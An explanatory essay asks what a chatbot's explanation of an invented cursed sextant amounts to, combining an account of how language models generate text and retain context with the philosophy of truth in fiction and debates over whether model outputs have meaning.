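# Can a language model explain what it invents?

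## Three questions in "Why is it cursed?"

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly working out what could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them for fiction as readily as for facts. A chatbot can invent a character, a town or an heirloom, and if someone asks why the heirloom has a certain flaw, it will give a fluent, usually sensible answer. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a statement true inside a story, and in recent years computer scientists have tested whether a model's statements about itself match anything that goes on in the model. It is hard to say what kind of statement a chatbot makes when it explains its own invention, because the explanation is about both the story and the model.

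One hypothetical example will serve throughout. For a ghost story, a user asks a model to suggest an object found in an antique shop. The model offers a brass sextant, an instrument sailors used to measure the height of the sun or a star, and adds that it is cursed. The user asks, "Why is it cursed?" The model answers that the sextant's maker drowned.

As conversation, this is perfectly ordinary. But the user's four words can ask for quite different things.

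The user may want more of the story, in which case the question asks for the *reason in the story*, meaning whatever caused the curse within the fiction. "Its maker drowned" is such an answer, and it is true if the drowning caused the curse in the story. It would be false if the model had already written that the maker died in bed at ninety and that a jilted navigator laid the curse. A register of real instrument makers can't be used to check the answer, because nobody who asks the question in this sense thinks the maker existed.

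A user who is learning to write might care more about the craft, and ask why the object has a curse and not a hidden compartment. This is a question about the *author's reason*, the consideration that led the writer to give the object that property. One answer might be, "You wanted a ghost story, and a curse makes the narrator afraid of the thing she has just bought." The answer is true only if the writer put the curse in because of that consideration, however good the consideration may be. A human novelist could give this answer and be mistaken or lying, for example if she used the curse because she had a cursed sextant left over from an abandoned draft. With a model, it is unclear to begin with whether it has considerations and acts on them in the sense the answer requires. If nothing in the model fits that description, the answer isn't true, though it may still be decent advice on plotting.

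Or the user wants to know the *cause of the output*, meaning the inputs, internal computations and training that produced the words. One answer might be that "ghost story" and "antique shop" in the request made the word "cursed" likely, that training on many tales of unlucky heirlooms had prepared the model to respond this way, and that a random draw then picked the word. Anyone with access to the model can test parts of this answer. They can run the request a few hundred times with "for a ghost story" and a few hundred times without it. If curses turn up just as often without the phrase, the answer is wrong about "ghost story", and "antique shop" may have been enough on its own.

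Some answers are ambiguous between these senses. "Because it's a ghost story" might give the author's reason, meaning that a consideration moved a writer, or the cause of the output, meaning that some words in the request changed the probability of "cursed". Both could be true. The answer "its maker drowned" is easier to classify. In the story, the maker drowns before the curse begins, but the model wrote "cursed" before it wrote the reply about the drowning. That reply therefore cannot have caused the word, though the model may already have represented the drowning in some form. A user who takes the reply as an account of why the model wrote "cursed" has mistaken an event in the story for an explanation of how the model produced the word.

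OpenAI's guide for developers uses a similar exchange as a programming example, in which "Tell me a joke" is followed by "Explain why this is funny". OpenAI remarks that the model has all the context it needs to answer well, which is true because what makes a joke funny is in the joke. The text of the joke doesn't settle the separate question of why the model told that joke rather than another.

### How the words come about

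Text goes into a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long inputs efficiently, describes the usual process. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the output of the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors it computes for each token at each layer are its *hidden states*, also called activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) summarizes this process as x → h → y, where x is the input text, h is the hidden states, and y is the output text.

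Each layer does two jobs. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, it first mixes information across the tokens and then puts each token's vector through a further function on its own. The mixing goes by the name of attention, and it works like this:

1. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and turns the results into weights that add up to one.
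3. It sums the values of those tokens in proportion to the weights.
4. It adds the result, suitably transformed, to the current token's hidden state, a step that *Expected Attention* (2025) spells out.

When the model reaches "is" in "The sextant is", the hidden state there can contain information from "ghost" and "antique", many tokens earlier. A token's hidden state never draws on later tokens.

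The model converts the final scores into probabilities. If *z*(*w*) is the score of token *w*, its probability is exp *z*(*w*) divided by the sum of exp *z* over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The sextant is" the model gives "cursed" a probability of 0.40, "haunted" 0.20 and "tarnished" 0.08, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Software outside the network then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.40 selects "cursed", and one from 0.40 up to 0.60 selects "haunted". If the draw is 0.31, the software appends "cursed" to the text, and the cycle starts again.

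Companies usually narrow the draw slightly. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a default "top_p" of 0.99 for recent models, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Developers also can't change those models' temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution, so they can't eliminate chance by setting it to zero.

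Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these steps. A long first stage runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make each token that really came next slightly more probable. Later stages adjust the same weights towards answers that human raters prefer or automatic checks score highly. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. If old brass objects in the training text tend to carry curses, the weights will reflect that, but they don't record which tale contributed what. A model that answers "I took the idea from Victorian sea stories" therefore has no such record to draw on, and is at best making a reasonable guess about its own training.

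### What is left when the follow-up arrives

Now the user types "Why is it cursed?" and the model has to answer with whatever it has.

The model has the conversation to work from. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the developer or OpenAI's own servers must send the earlier messages again with the new one. This doesn't mean that only the words survive, or that the model can only guess, as a stranger would, where its sextant's curse came from. The belief that it does is common enough that *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions "misconceptions" on the point and uses an explanation by a writer known as Janus to correct them.

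The belief leaves out the fact that a token draws only on earlier tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that nothing that arrives later can therefore alter its hidden states. The vectors at "The sextant is" are the same when the follow-up comes as they were when the model produced "cursed". For this reason, the software normally stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) adds that a service may keep the cache from one request to the next when the new request begins with the same text. If the service has discarded the cache, it can run the same text through the same model and get the same vectors, up to rounding error. Either way, the tokens of the new answer can attend to them. How much the new tokens take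 from each earlier token depends on their own queries, so the wording of the user's question affects what the model retrieves.

If the text and the weights together fix the hidden states, then in a sense the text did carry everything, but only for that model. A human reader of the conversation must work from the sentence "The sextant is cursed". The model also has the vectors that produced the word "cursed", along with anything those vectors encode that was never written down, so it is not confined to the evidence that any reader would have.

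This shows only that the earlier states are available to the model. A model that ignored them and made up a likely-sounding reason from the transcript would have the same wiring. Experiments can test whether models use those states when they talk about themselves. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept in the stored states and stopped the interference before asking the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations.

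The randomly drawn number, 0.31, never enters the network. It affects later computation only through the token "cursed", which the model processes like any other token, so a draw of 0.02 would have left everything the same. The probabilities do not go into the store either, because they are computed after the last layer, and at each layer a later token takes in only what earlier tokens held on entering that layer. But most of the computation that led to the probabilities is in the store, so a model could, in principle, detect that "haunted" had been a near rival. It could not find out why the draw favoured "cursed", since the only reason was the number. Someone who asks "why cursed and not haunted?", and means the cause of the output, should hear that the odds were two to one and the draw was random, which would be true on these made-up figures.

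Many current models also write private notes before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls reasoning. The model generates these notes token by token, as it does the answer, but the user can't read them as written. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or no text at all, and no text is the default on its newest models. Several of those models may refuse a request to print their internal reasoning in the answer. Claude may also skip the thinking when a request is simple, as a request for one spooky antique is.

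But the model might have written notes before it offered the sextant, such as "ghost story, so give it a curse; perhaps the maker died at sea". If those notes are still in the input when the follow-up arrives, the model can repeat them. Otherwise, it has to come up with a reason without them.

Which of these happens depends on the product and the year. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that, for o3 and o4-mini, the system removes the reasoning from turn one when turn two begins. In mid-2026, when GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI still described the same practice for multi-step conversations. Its guide now includes an option that gives the model the available reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists this option only for GPT-5.6 and later. Anthropic's larger models from Claude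 Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep the reasoning from previous turns by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the current turn. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, Gemini's reasoning carries over between turns in encrypted form if the developer sends it back. A person typing into a chat window generally won't know which of these applies.

Removing the notes also changes the hidden states computed for the text after them, because a token's hidden states depend on everything before it. If the model processes the remaining text again without the notes, the vectors at "The sextant is" will differ from the ones that produced "cursed". The argument that the old states are still there therefore holds only while all the earlier text remains, in the same order. It fails for the older part of a long conversation once a service has replaced that part with a summary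 to save space. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends this feature, called compaction, to developers.

Switching models mid-conversation completely breaks the link between inventing the curse and explaining it. Anthropic publishes a list of which Claude models can read one another's notes, and a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the earlier notes. If Fable had invented the sextant and Opus were asked why it was cursed, Opus would have only the transcript, without the notes or hidden states behind the curse. It could still answer that the maker drowned, and that would be no worse as a reason in the story.

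## What makes a reason true inside a story

Whether a reason in the story is true depends only on the story, whichever model supplies it. But neither the sextant nor its maker exists, so it is hard to see what could make one answer about them true and another false.

Philosophers call this the problem of truth in fiction, and their usual example is Sherlock Holmes. "Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" sounds true and "Holmes was a short-order cook in Paris" sounds false, though Holmes never existed. One common solution is that speakers leave out a prefix. They mean "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street", which is true of the real world because those stories exist in it.

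This still doesn't explain what makes the longer sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that what the text says isn't always true in the story, since some narrators are mad or unreliable. It is also true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, though Conan Doyle never mentions it. Readers evidently add facts from the real world, but they can't add all of them, because in the real world no famous detective called Holmes lived in Baker Street.

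### Lewis's analysis

The best-known account of what readers may add comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978). It goes in steps:

1. A storyteller pretends to pass on things she knows. Conan Doyle pretended to be Dr Watson, publishing his memoirs.
2. Consider the possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where someone tells the same story in the same words and isn't pretending. The teller there is reporting known fact.
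3. Of those worlds, keep the ones that differ least from the real world.
4. Whatever holds in the worlds that remain is true in the story.

A claim p is true in story F if, among the worlds where F is known fact, some world where p holds is more like ours, on balance, than any world where p doesn't hold.

Without the third step, very little would be true in any story. Watson could honestly write the same memoirs in a world where Holmes had only one nostril, so "Holmes had two nostrils" would not be true in the stories. García-Carpintero notes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that Lewis thought the analysis without this step would suit people who object to reading anything into a story. For everyone else, the third step discards the one-nostril world because it differs from ours for no reason.

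Comparison with the real world has the opposite fault of making too much true in the story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, that is true in the Holmes stories too. A harder case is "The Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Conan Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that this snake is not a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope. On Lewis's analysis so far, Holmes got the case wrong, but no one reads the story that way.

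Lewis therefore offered another version, which replaces the real world with the worlds that the author's community believed in. The beliefs that count are those that nearly everyone held and knew everyone else held. Victorian readers had no objection to a snake on a rope, so Holmes was right. Nobody held a belief about the exact number of Napoleon's hairs. But this version also has odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Victorian novel that never touches on religion. On this version, God exists in that novel because Victorian England openly believed in him. Lewis didn't choose between his versions, because he thought each captured how some people talk about stories.

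The story of the user's sextant is very short. Someone finds a cursed brass sextant in an antique shop. In the worlds most like ours where someone tells this story as fact, the sextant can measure the height of the sun, and somebody made it. Both things are therefore true in the story, though the model wrote neither.

The maker's death is a different case. In some of the worlds where the story is fact, he drowned and the drowning caused the curse, while in others he died in bed and a jilted navigator laid the curse. Neither group of worlds is more like the real world, since real instrument makers have died in all sorts of ways and real sextants don't carry curses. So it is neither true nor false in the story that the maker drowned.

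The version that uses shared beliefs leads to the same conclusion, because no community has beliefs about the maker of this sextant. This version also leaves unclear whose beliefs would count. A novel comes from a particular time and place, but a model learns from text that people wrote in many countries over centuries. The user's own circle seems the most sensible choice, since the story is for the user.

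Other stories might help determine what is true in a story when the real world doesn't. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch. Scrulch breathes fire even if the tale barely mentions it, because the audience combines what it learns from all its dragon stories. Similarly, readers of ghost stories may assume that a curse harms the owner, and perhaps that some death or wrong caused it, but they don't assume that an instrument maker drowned.

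### How many children had Lady Macbeth?

Critics have long asked, as a joke, how many children Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth had. She says she has nursed a baby, but the play never gives a number. If we take her at her word, it is true in the play that she had at least one child. It isn't true in the play that she had exactly one, or exactly two, because the possible worlds closest to the play include some where she had one and some where she had two.

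A reader of *Macbeth* who can't say how many children Lady Macbeth had has read the play correctly, because it doesn't give a number. This differs from a historian not knowing how many children a medieval queen had, since a parish register might supply that fact.

Every story is incomplete in this way, and a two-sentence story leaves most things unspecified. When the model wrote that the sextant was cursed and stopped there, the story may have contained no fact about why. (Whether the model's hidden states already encoded a reason is a separate question about the model, not the story.) It may not even have been true in the story that something caused the curse, since ghost stories can leave a curse without an origin.

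García-Carpintero discusses a distinction between gaps in a story that readers may fill either way and gaps they shouldn't try to fill. In *The Turn of the Screw*, Henry James lets readers imagine either that the ghosts are real or that the governess is deluded, and both readings are good. Inspector Lestrade's blood type is also left open, but a reader who starts imagining it is no longer following the story. The philosopher Kendall Walton calls such pointless questions "silly questions", and one of his examples is how Othello manages to produce such fine verse in his distress. "Why is it cursed?" is an obvious question to ask about a cursed object, so it isn't silly, even though the story so far contains no answer.

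### What readers take for granted

On Lewis's analysis, what usually happens to people in the real world is also what usually happens to people in the story, but that doesn't settle what happens to any one character. Most instrument makers don't drown, and a reader who knew only that the sextant had a maker would be unlikely to imagine that he had drowned, but the analysis leaves open whether he did.

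In *Elusive Fictional Truth*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022) discuss Harry Potter's teeth. No sentence in the books rules out false teeth, and some real young people have them, but readers assume that Harry's teeth are his own. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that this is true in the story *by default*, because everybody ignores the alternative.

The idea that a claim can be true by default in a fiction is adapted from Lewis's later work on knowledge. Suppose a parent has watched her child walk into school. Lewis held that she knows the child is there because her evidence rules out every possibility in which the child is elsewhere, except those she can properly ignore. If a sceptic asks whether she dropped off a goblin in disguise, she is no longer ignoring that possibility, so she can't truly claim to know. Likewise, a claim is true by default in a fiction when readers properly ignore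 every way it could be false. Once one of those ways is mentioned, the claim is no longer true by default.

Asking whether the members of a fictional family are blood relatives can be enough to stop it being true by default that they are. Bourne and Caddick Bourne also discuss the casting of Noma Dumezweni, a black actor, as Hermione in a 2016 play. Many readers had assumed that Hermione was white in the books, although Rowling pointed out that she had never specified this. On their account, it may well have been true by default for those readers that Hermione was white, but after the casting the books left this open.

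Bourne and Caddick Bourne hold that the words of a text make a fiction only together with a conversation about them, so a new conversation can give the same words a different fictional world. They reject the more natural view that a question about a finished book shows readers what the text never settled, rather than changing what is true in it. But they think such changes have limits. A class that has briefly discussed whether Macbeth's witches are merely odd women will soon go back to treating them as witches, and the suggestion that Holmes is a robot made partly of organic material is not worth raising.

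On this view, the user's follow-up can also change what is true of the sextant. "Is it really cursed?" would introduce the possibility that the shopkeeper made up the curse to raise the price. "Why is it cursed?" accepts the curse but raises a range of possible origins. Perhaps some readers had assumed a death at sea, because the object is a sextant, and perhaps that was true by default. Once the user has asked, murder, theft and a broken engagement are also possible, and no origin is true by default. Asking the question is therefore a poor way to find out what was true by default beforehand.

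The model's reply then narrows the possibilities again if it counts as part of the story. If it counts only as a comment on the story, it has much less power over what is true in it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne hold that an author's remarks outside the fiction can unsettle a default but can't reveal a truth that was hidden from readers, though others give authors far more authority.

### Rowling and Dumbledore

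On 19 October 2007, after finishing the Harry Potter series, J. K. Rowling told an audience at Carnegie Hall that she had "always thought of Dumbledore as gay". Some readers were delighted, some were dismayed, and some denied that she could still decide the matter. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler sets out the dispute in *Is Dumbledore Gay?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine.

Gendler separates a story's primary truths, which appear on the page, from its secondary truths, which don't, such as that Hermione has ten fingers. No sentence in the books states that Dumbledore is gay, so if it is true, it must also be secondary. The text is compatible with his being gay but doesn't strictly imply it. Dumbledore recalls how the ideas of his friend Grindelwald "inflamed" him, and Rowling never gives him a romance with a woman.

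Rowling's defenders can point out that she invented Dumbledore. At Carnegie Hall she also said that Neville Longbottom married Hannah Abbott, and readers who accept that on her word need a reason to reject her statement that Dumbledore was in love with Grindelwald. Love would also help explain why so clever a man misjudged him. The critic E. D. Hirsch argued that an author's intention fixes the correct reading of a text, and that readers who ignore it only use the text for their own purposes. The philosopher Kathleen Stock goes further, arguing, with some qualifications, that what is true in a fiction is whatever the real author intends her audience to imagine.

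The best argument against Rowling is that speakers of a language share the meanings of its words, so an author can't make her words mean something just by deciding that they do. Nor can she add a fact to seven published books by having had it in mind. If the books imply that Dumbledore is gay, any careful reader can discover it without her help. Otherwise, how she privately pictures him is only a fact about her. One reader wrote that Rowling had "missed her chance" to tell anyone anything new about her characters unless she produced a Book Eight.

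That reader would accept the fact as true in the series if Rowling had put it in an eighth book. So both sides allow her to add to the story, but they disagree about whether a remark at Carnegie Hall is an addition.

With a chatbot, it is often hard to separate the story from later comments on it. The sextant was introduced in a chat message, and so was its drowned maker. The conversation is more like a serial than a novel, and Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe how a later instalment of a serial can change what is true in the story. The first *Star Wars* film, taken alone, makes it true that Luke Skywalker's father is a dead hero, but in the next film he turns out to be Darth Vader. Even a reader who rejected Rowling's announcement could therefore accept "its maker drowned" as the next instalment. But if the user has already published the ghost story and comes back a year later to ask about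 the curse, the reply is only a comment on a finished work, and the user has a better claim than the model to be the work's author.

### A writer with no intentions

Most of this assumes a writer who pretends or intends. *Texts Without Authors* supposes that a language model does neither, and asks what could then determine the meaning of the model's text. On this view, the person who typed the prompt can't be the author, because they neither produce the words nor know in advance what they will be.

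According to the paper, a person can present such writing to an audience as a text, even though it might seem to have no meaning. For example, if the wind happened to arrange rocks into a line of Shakespeare, someone could photograph the rocks and present them as a text. The paper calls this person a curator and the result an "Artificial Text", which has no author but depends on a human being for its status as a text. Collections of machine-written poetry belong in this group. The paper then tests six theories of literary meaning on such texts.

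| Theory | What fixes the meaning | Result without an author |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme actual intentionalism | The author's intention, whatever the words normally mean | Fails, as there is no intention |
| Modest actual intentionalism, strict form | The author's intention where the words can bear it; otherwise the passage is meaningless | Fails, as the whole text would be meaningless |
| Modest actual intentionalism, lenient form | The same, but otherwise convention decides or the passage stays ambiguous | Turns into conventionalism |
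| Conventionalism | The conventions of the language | Survives |
| Actual author hypothetical intentionalism | An informed audience's best hypothesis about the real author's intentions | Fails, as there is no real author |
| Postulated author hypothetical intentionalism | An informed audience's best hypothesis about what an ideal author would have meant | Survives |

The paper prefers the postulated author to convention alone because some texts have meanings that their individual sentences don't. *Via: 48 Dante Variations* gives the opening of the *Inferno* in Italian, followed by 47 English translations. The work as a whole is about translation, though no single line is. *Death of an Author*, a detective novella that Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with models such as ChatGPT, comments on how it was made. Readers can find these meanings by imagining an ideal author behind the words,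 but not by applying the rules of English alone.

These examples don't fully support the conclusion. A person assembled *Via* from existing translations, and Marche presumably had intentions about his novella, so an old-fashioned intentionalist could credit both meanings to them. The argument ruling out the other theories is sounder, but it depends on the premise that models have no intentions, which the paper adopts from earlier philosophers without defending it.

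Literary meaning also differs from truth in a story. It is true in *Animal Farm* that pigs take over a farm, while the book's literary meaning concerns political struggle. The user wants to know about the sextant, not its symbolism. The philosopher Gregory Currie has applied much the same idea to truth in fiction, and *Texts Without Authors* treats his "fictional author" as roughly equivalent to the postulated author. Currie's fictional author is a character whom readers construct as they read, someone who knows the events and is telling them. A claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the fictional author believes it.

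This works for the sextant whether or not the model has beliefs. The user imagines a teller who knows about the shop and the curse. Nothing suggests that this teller believes the maker drowned until the model's reply, which gives the user good reason to think so. On Stock's account, not even the curse is true in the story if the writer is a model without intentions, because the real author doesn't intend anyone to imagine anything. That seems a serious problem for the account, since a user who reads that the sextant is cursed knows what to imagine.

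### Adding to the story and getting it wrong

If the story left the cause of the curse open, the reply "its maker drowned" can't misreport the cause. It makes the drowning true in the story from then on. Walton compares fiction to children's games in which tree stumps count as bears. A child who announces that the biggest stump is the mother bear hasn't made a mistake about the stump, though the other players can refuse to go along. The user can likewise replace the drowning with a murdered smuggler, because the ghost story is theirs.

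The reply can override something the story only implied. Suppose the reply is that the maker drowned last spring. Readers will have assumed that a sextant in an antique shop was old and its maker long dead, but the model never wrote that. Perhaps the sextant is a recent copy that the shopkeeper is passing off as an antique.

Text the model has already written is harder to override. Suppose its first message had read, "A brass sextant, cursed by a jilted navigator." The user asks why the sextant is cursed, and the model replies that its maker drowned. Both statements can be true, since the navigator might have laid the curse and the maker might have been its first victim. But then the drowning is an effect of the curse, so the reply is still a wrong answer to the user's question.

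If the first message also had the maker dying in bed at ninety, there would be no possible world in which a teller reports all of it as known fact. Applied directly, Lewis's analysis would then make anything true in the story, including that the sextant is a teapot. Lewis had met the problem in Conan Doyle, who put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. He proposed splitting such a story into consistent pieces. In 1978 he counted as true only what holds in every piece, so that Watson has a wound but no particular location for it. By the time of the *Postscripts* he preferred to count whatever holds in at least one piece. It is then true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not that it is in both. The same rule makes it true that the sextant's maker drowned and true that he died in bed, but not that he did both.

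This is a charitable way to treat Conan Doyle, whose two passages were both narration. But the user asked about something the model had already written. Unless the reply signals a twist, such as the shopkeeper having lied about the deathbed, the sensible reading is that the model got its own story wrong. The user can show this from the earlier text, without knowing anything about hidden states.

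## Can a model mean what it narrates?

A user can notice that a model has contradicted its own story without deciding whether the model meant any of it. That question does matter when the model gives an author's reason for something in the story, because only a writer who was trying to do something can have such a reason.

The word "mean" has several senses, which makes this question harder. The sentence "The sextant is cursed" has a meaning in English, whoever writes it. A shopkeeper who mutters it to his assistant may mean something further, perhaps that they will never sell the sextant. If he says it to a customer as a sincere warning, he also asserts it, or puts it forward as true. A sentence can keep its English meaning when nobody means anything by it, and a speaker can mean something without asserting it.

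### What a speaker adds to a sentence

Philosophers usually start from Paul Grice's account of what speakers mean. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished what a speaker means from the sense in which spots mean measles. A patient's spots can mean measles only if he has measles, but a shopkeeper can mean that a sextant is cursed when it isn't.

On Grice's final account, which the University of Washington page *Grice on Meaning* builds up in stages, the shopkeeper needs three intentions:

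1. He intends the customer to believe that the sextant is cursed.
2. He intends her to recognise that he intends this.
3. He intends her to believe it because she recognises it.

Suppose he slips a forged letter about the curse into the sextant's case. He wants the customer to believe in the curse but hides this from her, so he hasn't told her anything. Or suppose he openly hands her the death certificates of the last four owners. She can see what he wants her to believe, but she believes it because of the certificates, so he has shown her something instead of telling her.

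According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice also hoped to explain a sentence's lasting, conventional meaning by what people intended when they used it on particular occasions. If he was right, a model would have no English to learn from unless people had meant things by it.

### Pretending to assert

Storytellers don't fit Grice's account as it stands, since they don't want anyone to believe them. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) compared a New York Times report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. In the report, Eileen Shanahan wrote that officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's. In the novel, a second lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in April 1916. Shanahan makes an assertion, which commits her to its truth. She must also believe it and be able to give evidence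 for it, and it mustn't already be obvious to everyone. Murdoch uses her words just as literally, but the fact that the lieutenant never existed doesn't make her a liar.

Searle argues that Murdoch is pretending to make assertions, without trying to deceive anyone. She is like someone who impersonates Nixon in a game of charades, rather than someone who does it to get past the Secret Service. The conventions of storytelling suspend the rules of assertion without changing what the words mean. Searle rejects the alternative view that she is performing a different act, telling a story, which has its own rules. He reasons that the act a speaker performs normally depends on what the sentence means, so if sentences were used to perform a different act in novels, they would have different meanings there, and readers would have to learn English again.

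Not everyone accepts the part about pretending, but García-Carpintero notes that most accounts of fiction agree that an author doesn't assert the sentences of the story. So a human who writes "The sextant is cursed" in a ghost story makes no claim about the world. A model's lack of belief in the curse is therefore no objection to its storytelling, since most writers of ghost stories don't believe in their curses either.

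Searle's rules are suspended only within the story. "Its maker drowned" continues the pretence, and it would be silly to ask for evidence. "I gave it a curse because you wanted a ghost story" is a claim about how a real piece of text came about, and all of Searle's rules apply to anyone who asserts it. A chatbot's message can move from the story to such a claim in consecutive sentences without any grammatical sign of the change.

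Searle's account also requires the storyteller to have intentions, which a model may lack. To pretend to assert something, a person must intend to pretend, and Searle concludes that only the author's intentions, and no feature of the wording, make a text fiction. A model without intentions couldn't even pretend to assert that the sextant was cursed.

Gregory Currie (2014), in *Standing in the last ditch*, defends a rival account that is closer to Grice's. He thinks storytellers earnestly invite people to imagine things. The writer intends her readers to imagine that the sextant is cursed and to recognise that she intends this. A human narrator can therefore mean something by the sentence without meaning it as a report. This account also requires intentions.

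### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about models can now argue as follows:

1. To mean something by a story, a narrator must have intentions towards an audience, such as intending them to imagine a cursed sextant.
2. Language models have no intentions towards an audience.
3. So a model that produces a ghost story means nothing by it, though the text has its ordinary meaning in English.

Some philosophers think this concedes too much, because without intentions the text wouldn't have a meaning either. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine that a woman, Sita, sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Yet what she said seems to be false, and it could be false only if her intention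 settled which kind of bat her word stood for. If a model had produced the same sentence, no intention would have settled what "bat" stood for.

They find the same problem in pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. They then extend the argument to every expression, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker's intention determines which one is in use. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

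Hattangadi and Schoubye's individual cases pose little problem for the sextant example. When the user asks "Why is it cursed?" and the model answers "Its maker drowned", the question makes clear enough what "its" refers to. Hattangadi and Schoubye make a similar exception when they discuss the word "tall", setting aside outputs that borrow their meaning from the user's prompt. Their general argument is more serious, because it also applies to "maker" and "drowned". But a photocopy of an English page is in English even though the photocopier never intended to use English.

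Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) starts from cases like this. It examines a view it calls *bibliotechnism*, on which models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The view develops a suggestion by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls models a "cultural technology". Suppose a loose page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to the poet, because its causal history leads back to a word that a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning. Words that come directly from an agent have *basic* meaning.

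The obvious difficulty is that a model writes sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this by considering simpler programs. One draws single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy of a meaningful word, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like letters the wind has blown into the sand. Another takes a complete sentence and replaces any names with other names. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but still meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

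A sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense. One suggestion is that a sentence is meaningful if a person could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Models trained on meaningful text overwhelmingly produce more of it, just as models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The words in a new sentence, and whatever binds them together, therefore inherit their meanings from the training text. On this account, "The sextant is cursed" is meaningful when a model writes it, even if the model means nothing by it.

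Others reach the same conclusion differently. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models can use names with their normal reference, relying on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory that names pass from speaker to speaker along causal chains. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to those chains but holds that its outputs can still be true or false because of the intentions behind its design. These accounts disagree about the mechanism, but none requires the model to have intentions of its own.

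### Stories without a storyteller

One could also reject the sceptical argument's starting premise, that a story needs somebody's intentions. Kendall Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could read, laugh at and find exciting. He considers it a full-fledged story because, in his view, something is fiction if its function is to guide what people imagine, whether or not anyone made it for that purpose.

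Currie disagrees. He points out that people can see faces in clouds and paintings, but only paintings depict faces, because only paintings have makers who intended them to. Similarly, readers could use the Bible, *Middlemarch* or some erosion marks as a guide to imagining, but only *Middlemarch* is fiction. On Walton's view, the model's sextant belongs to a fiction as soon as the user treats the text as a story, whereas on Currie's view somebody with the right intentions must have made the text. The user has such intentions but didn't write the text.

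Currie isn't confident of his own position, though he defends a deliberately weak version of it: if the makers of two works had the same communicative intentions, sentence by sentence, then the works are fiction to the same degree. Even this may be too strong. A woman who says "I have two children" arguably implies that she has only two, whether or not she intends to, so part of a story's content may not come from its author's intentions. How vividly readers imagine the events may matter too, and authors can't easily control that. Currie admits that if these objections succeed, he can say only that intentions contribute something, which he finds comparatively uninteresting.

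He has retreated considerably, but his doubts are about what else matters besides intentions, and they don't show that a text with no intentions behind it could be fiction. A sceptic about models can also accept Walton's view completely. The cracks in the rock may tell a story about three bears, but the rock doesn't mean anything by it. If the model is like the rock, the user has a real ghost story that nobody told.

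Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses Walton's theory to explain why people talk to chatbots as if there were a storyteller. He takes seriously the arguments that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, including one from intentions and one from conventions. Driving on the left is a convention because drivers could do otherwise, but a heart can't choose how it pumps blood, so it isn't following a convention. If a program can't do otherwise, it isn't following the conventions of English either. Mallory concludes that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but *fictionally* meaningful, because users make believe that someone has said something to them.

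In Walton's theory, an object can be a prop in make-believe whatever its origin. An actor playing Brutus can stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, text on a screen can make it true in the user's game of make-believe that a character has spoken.

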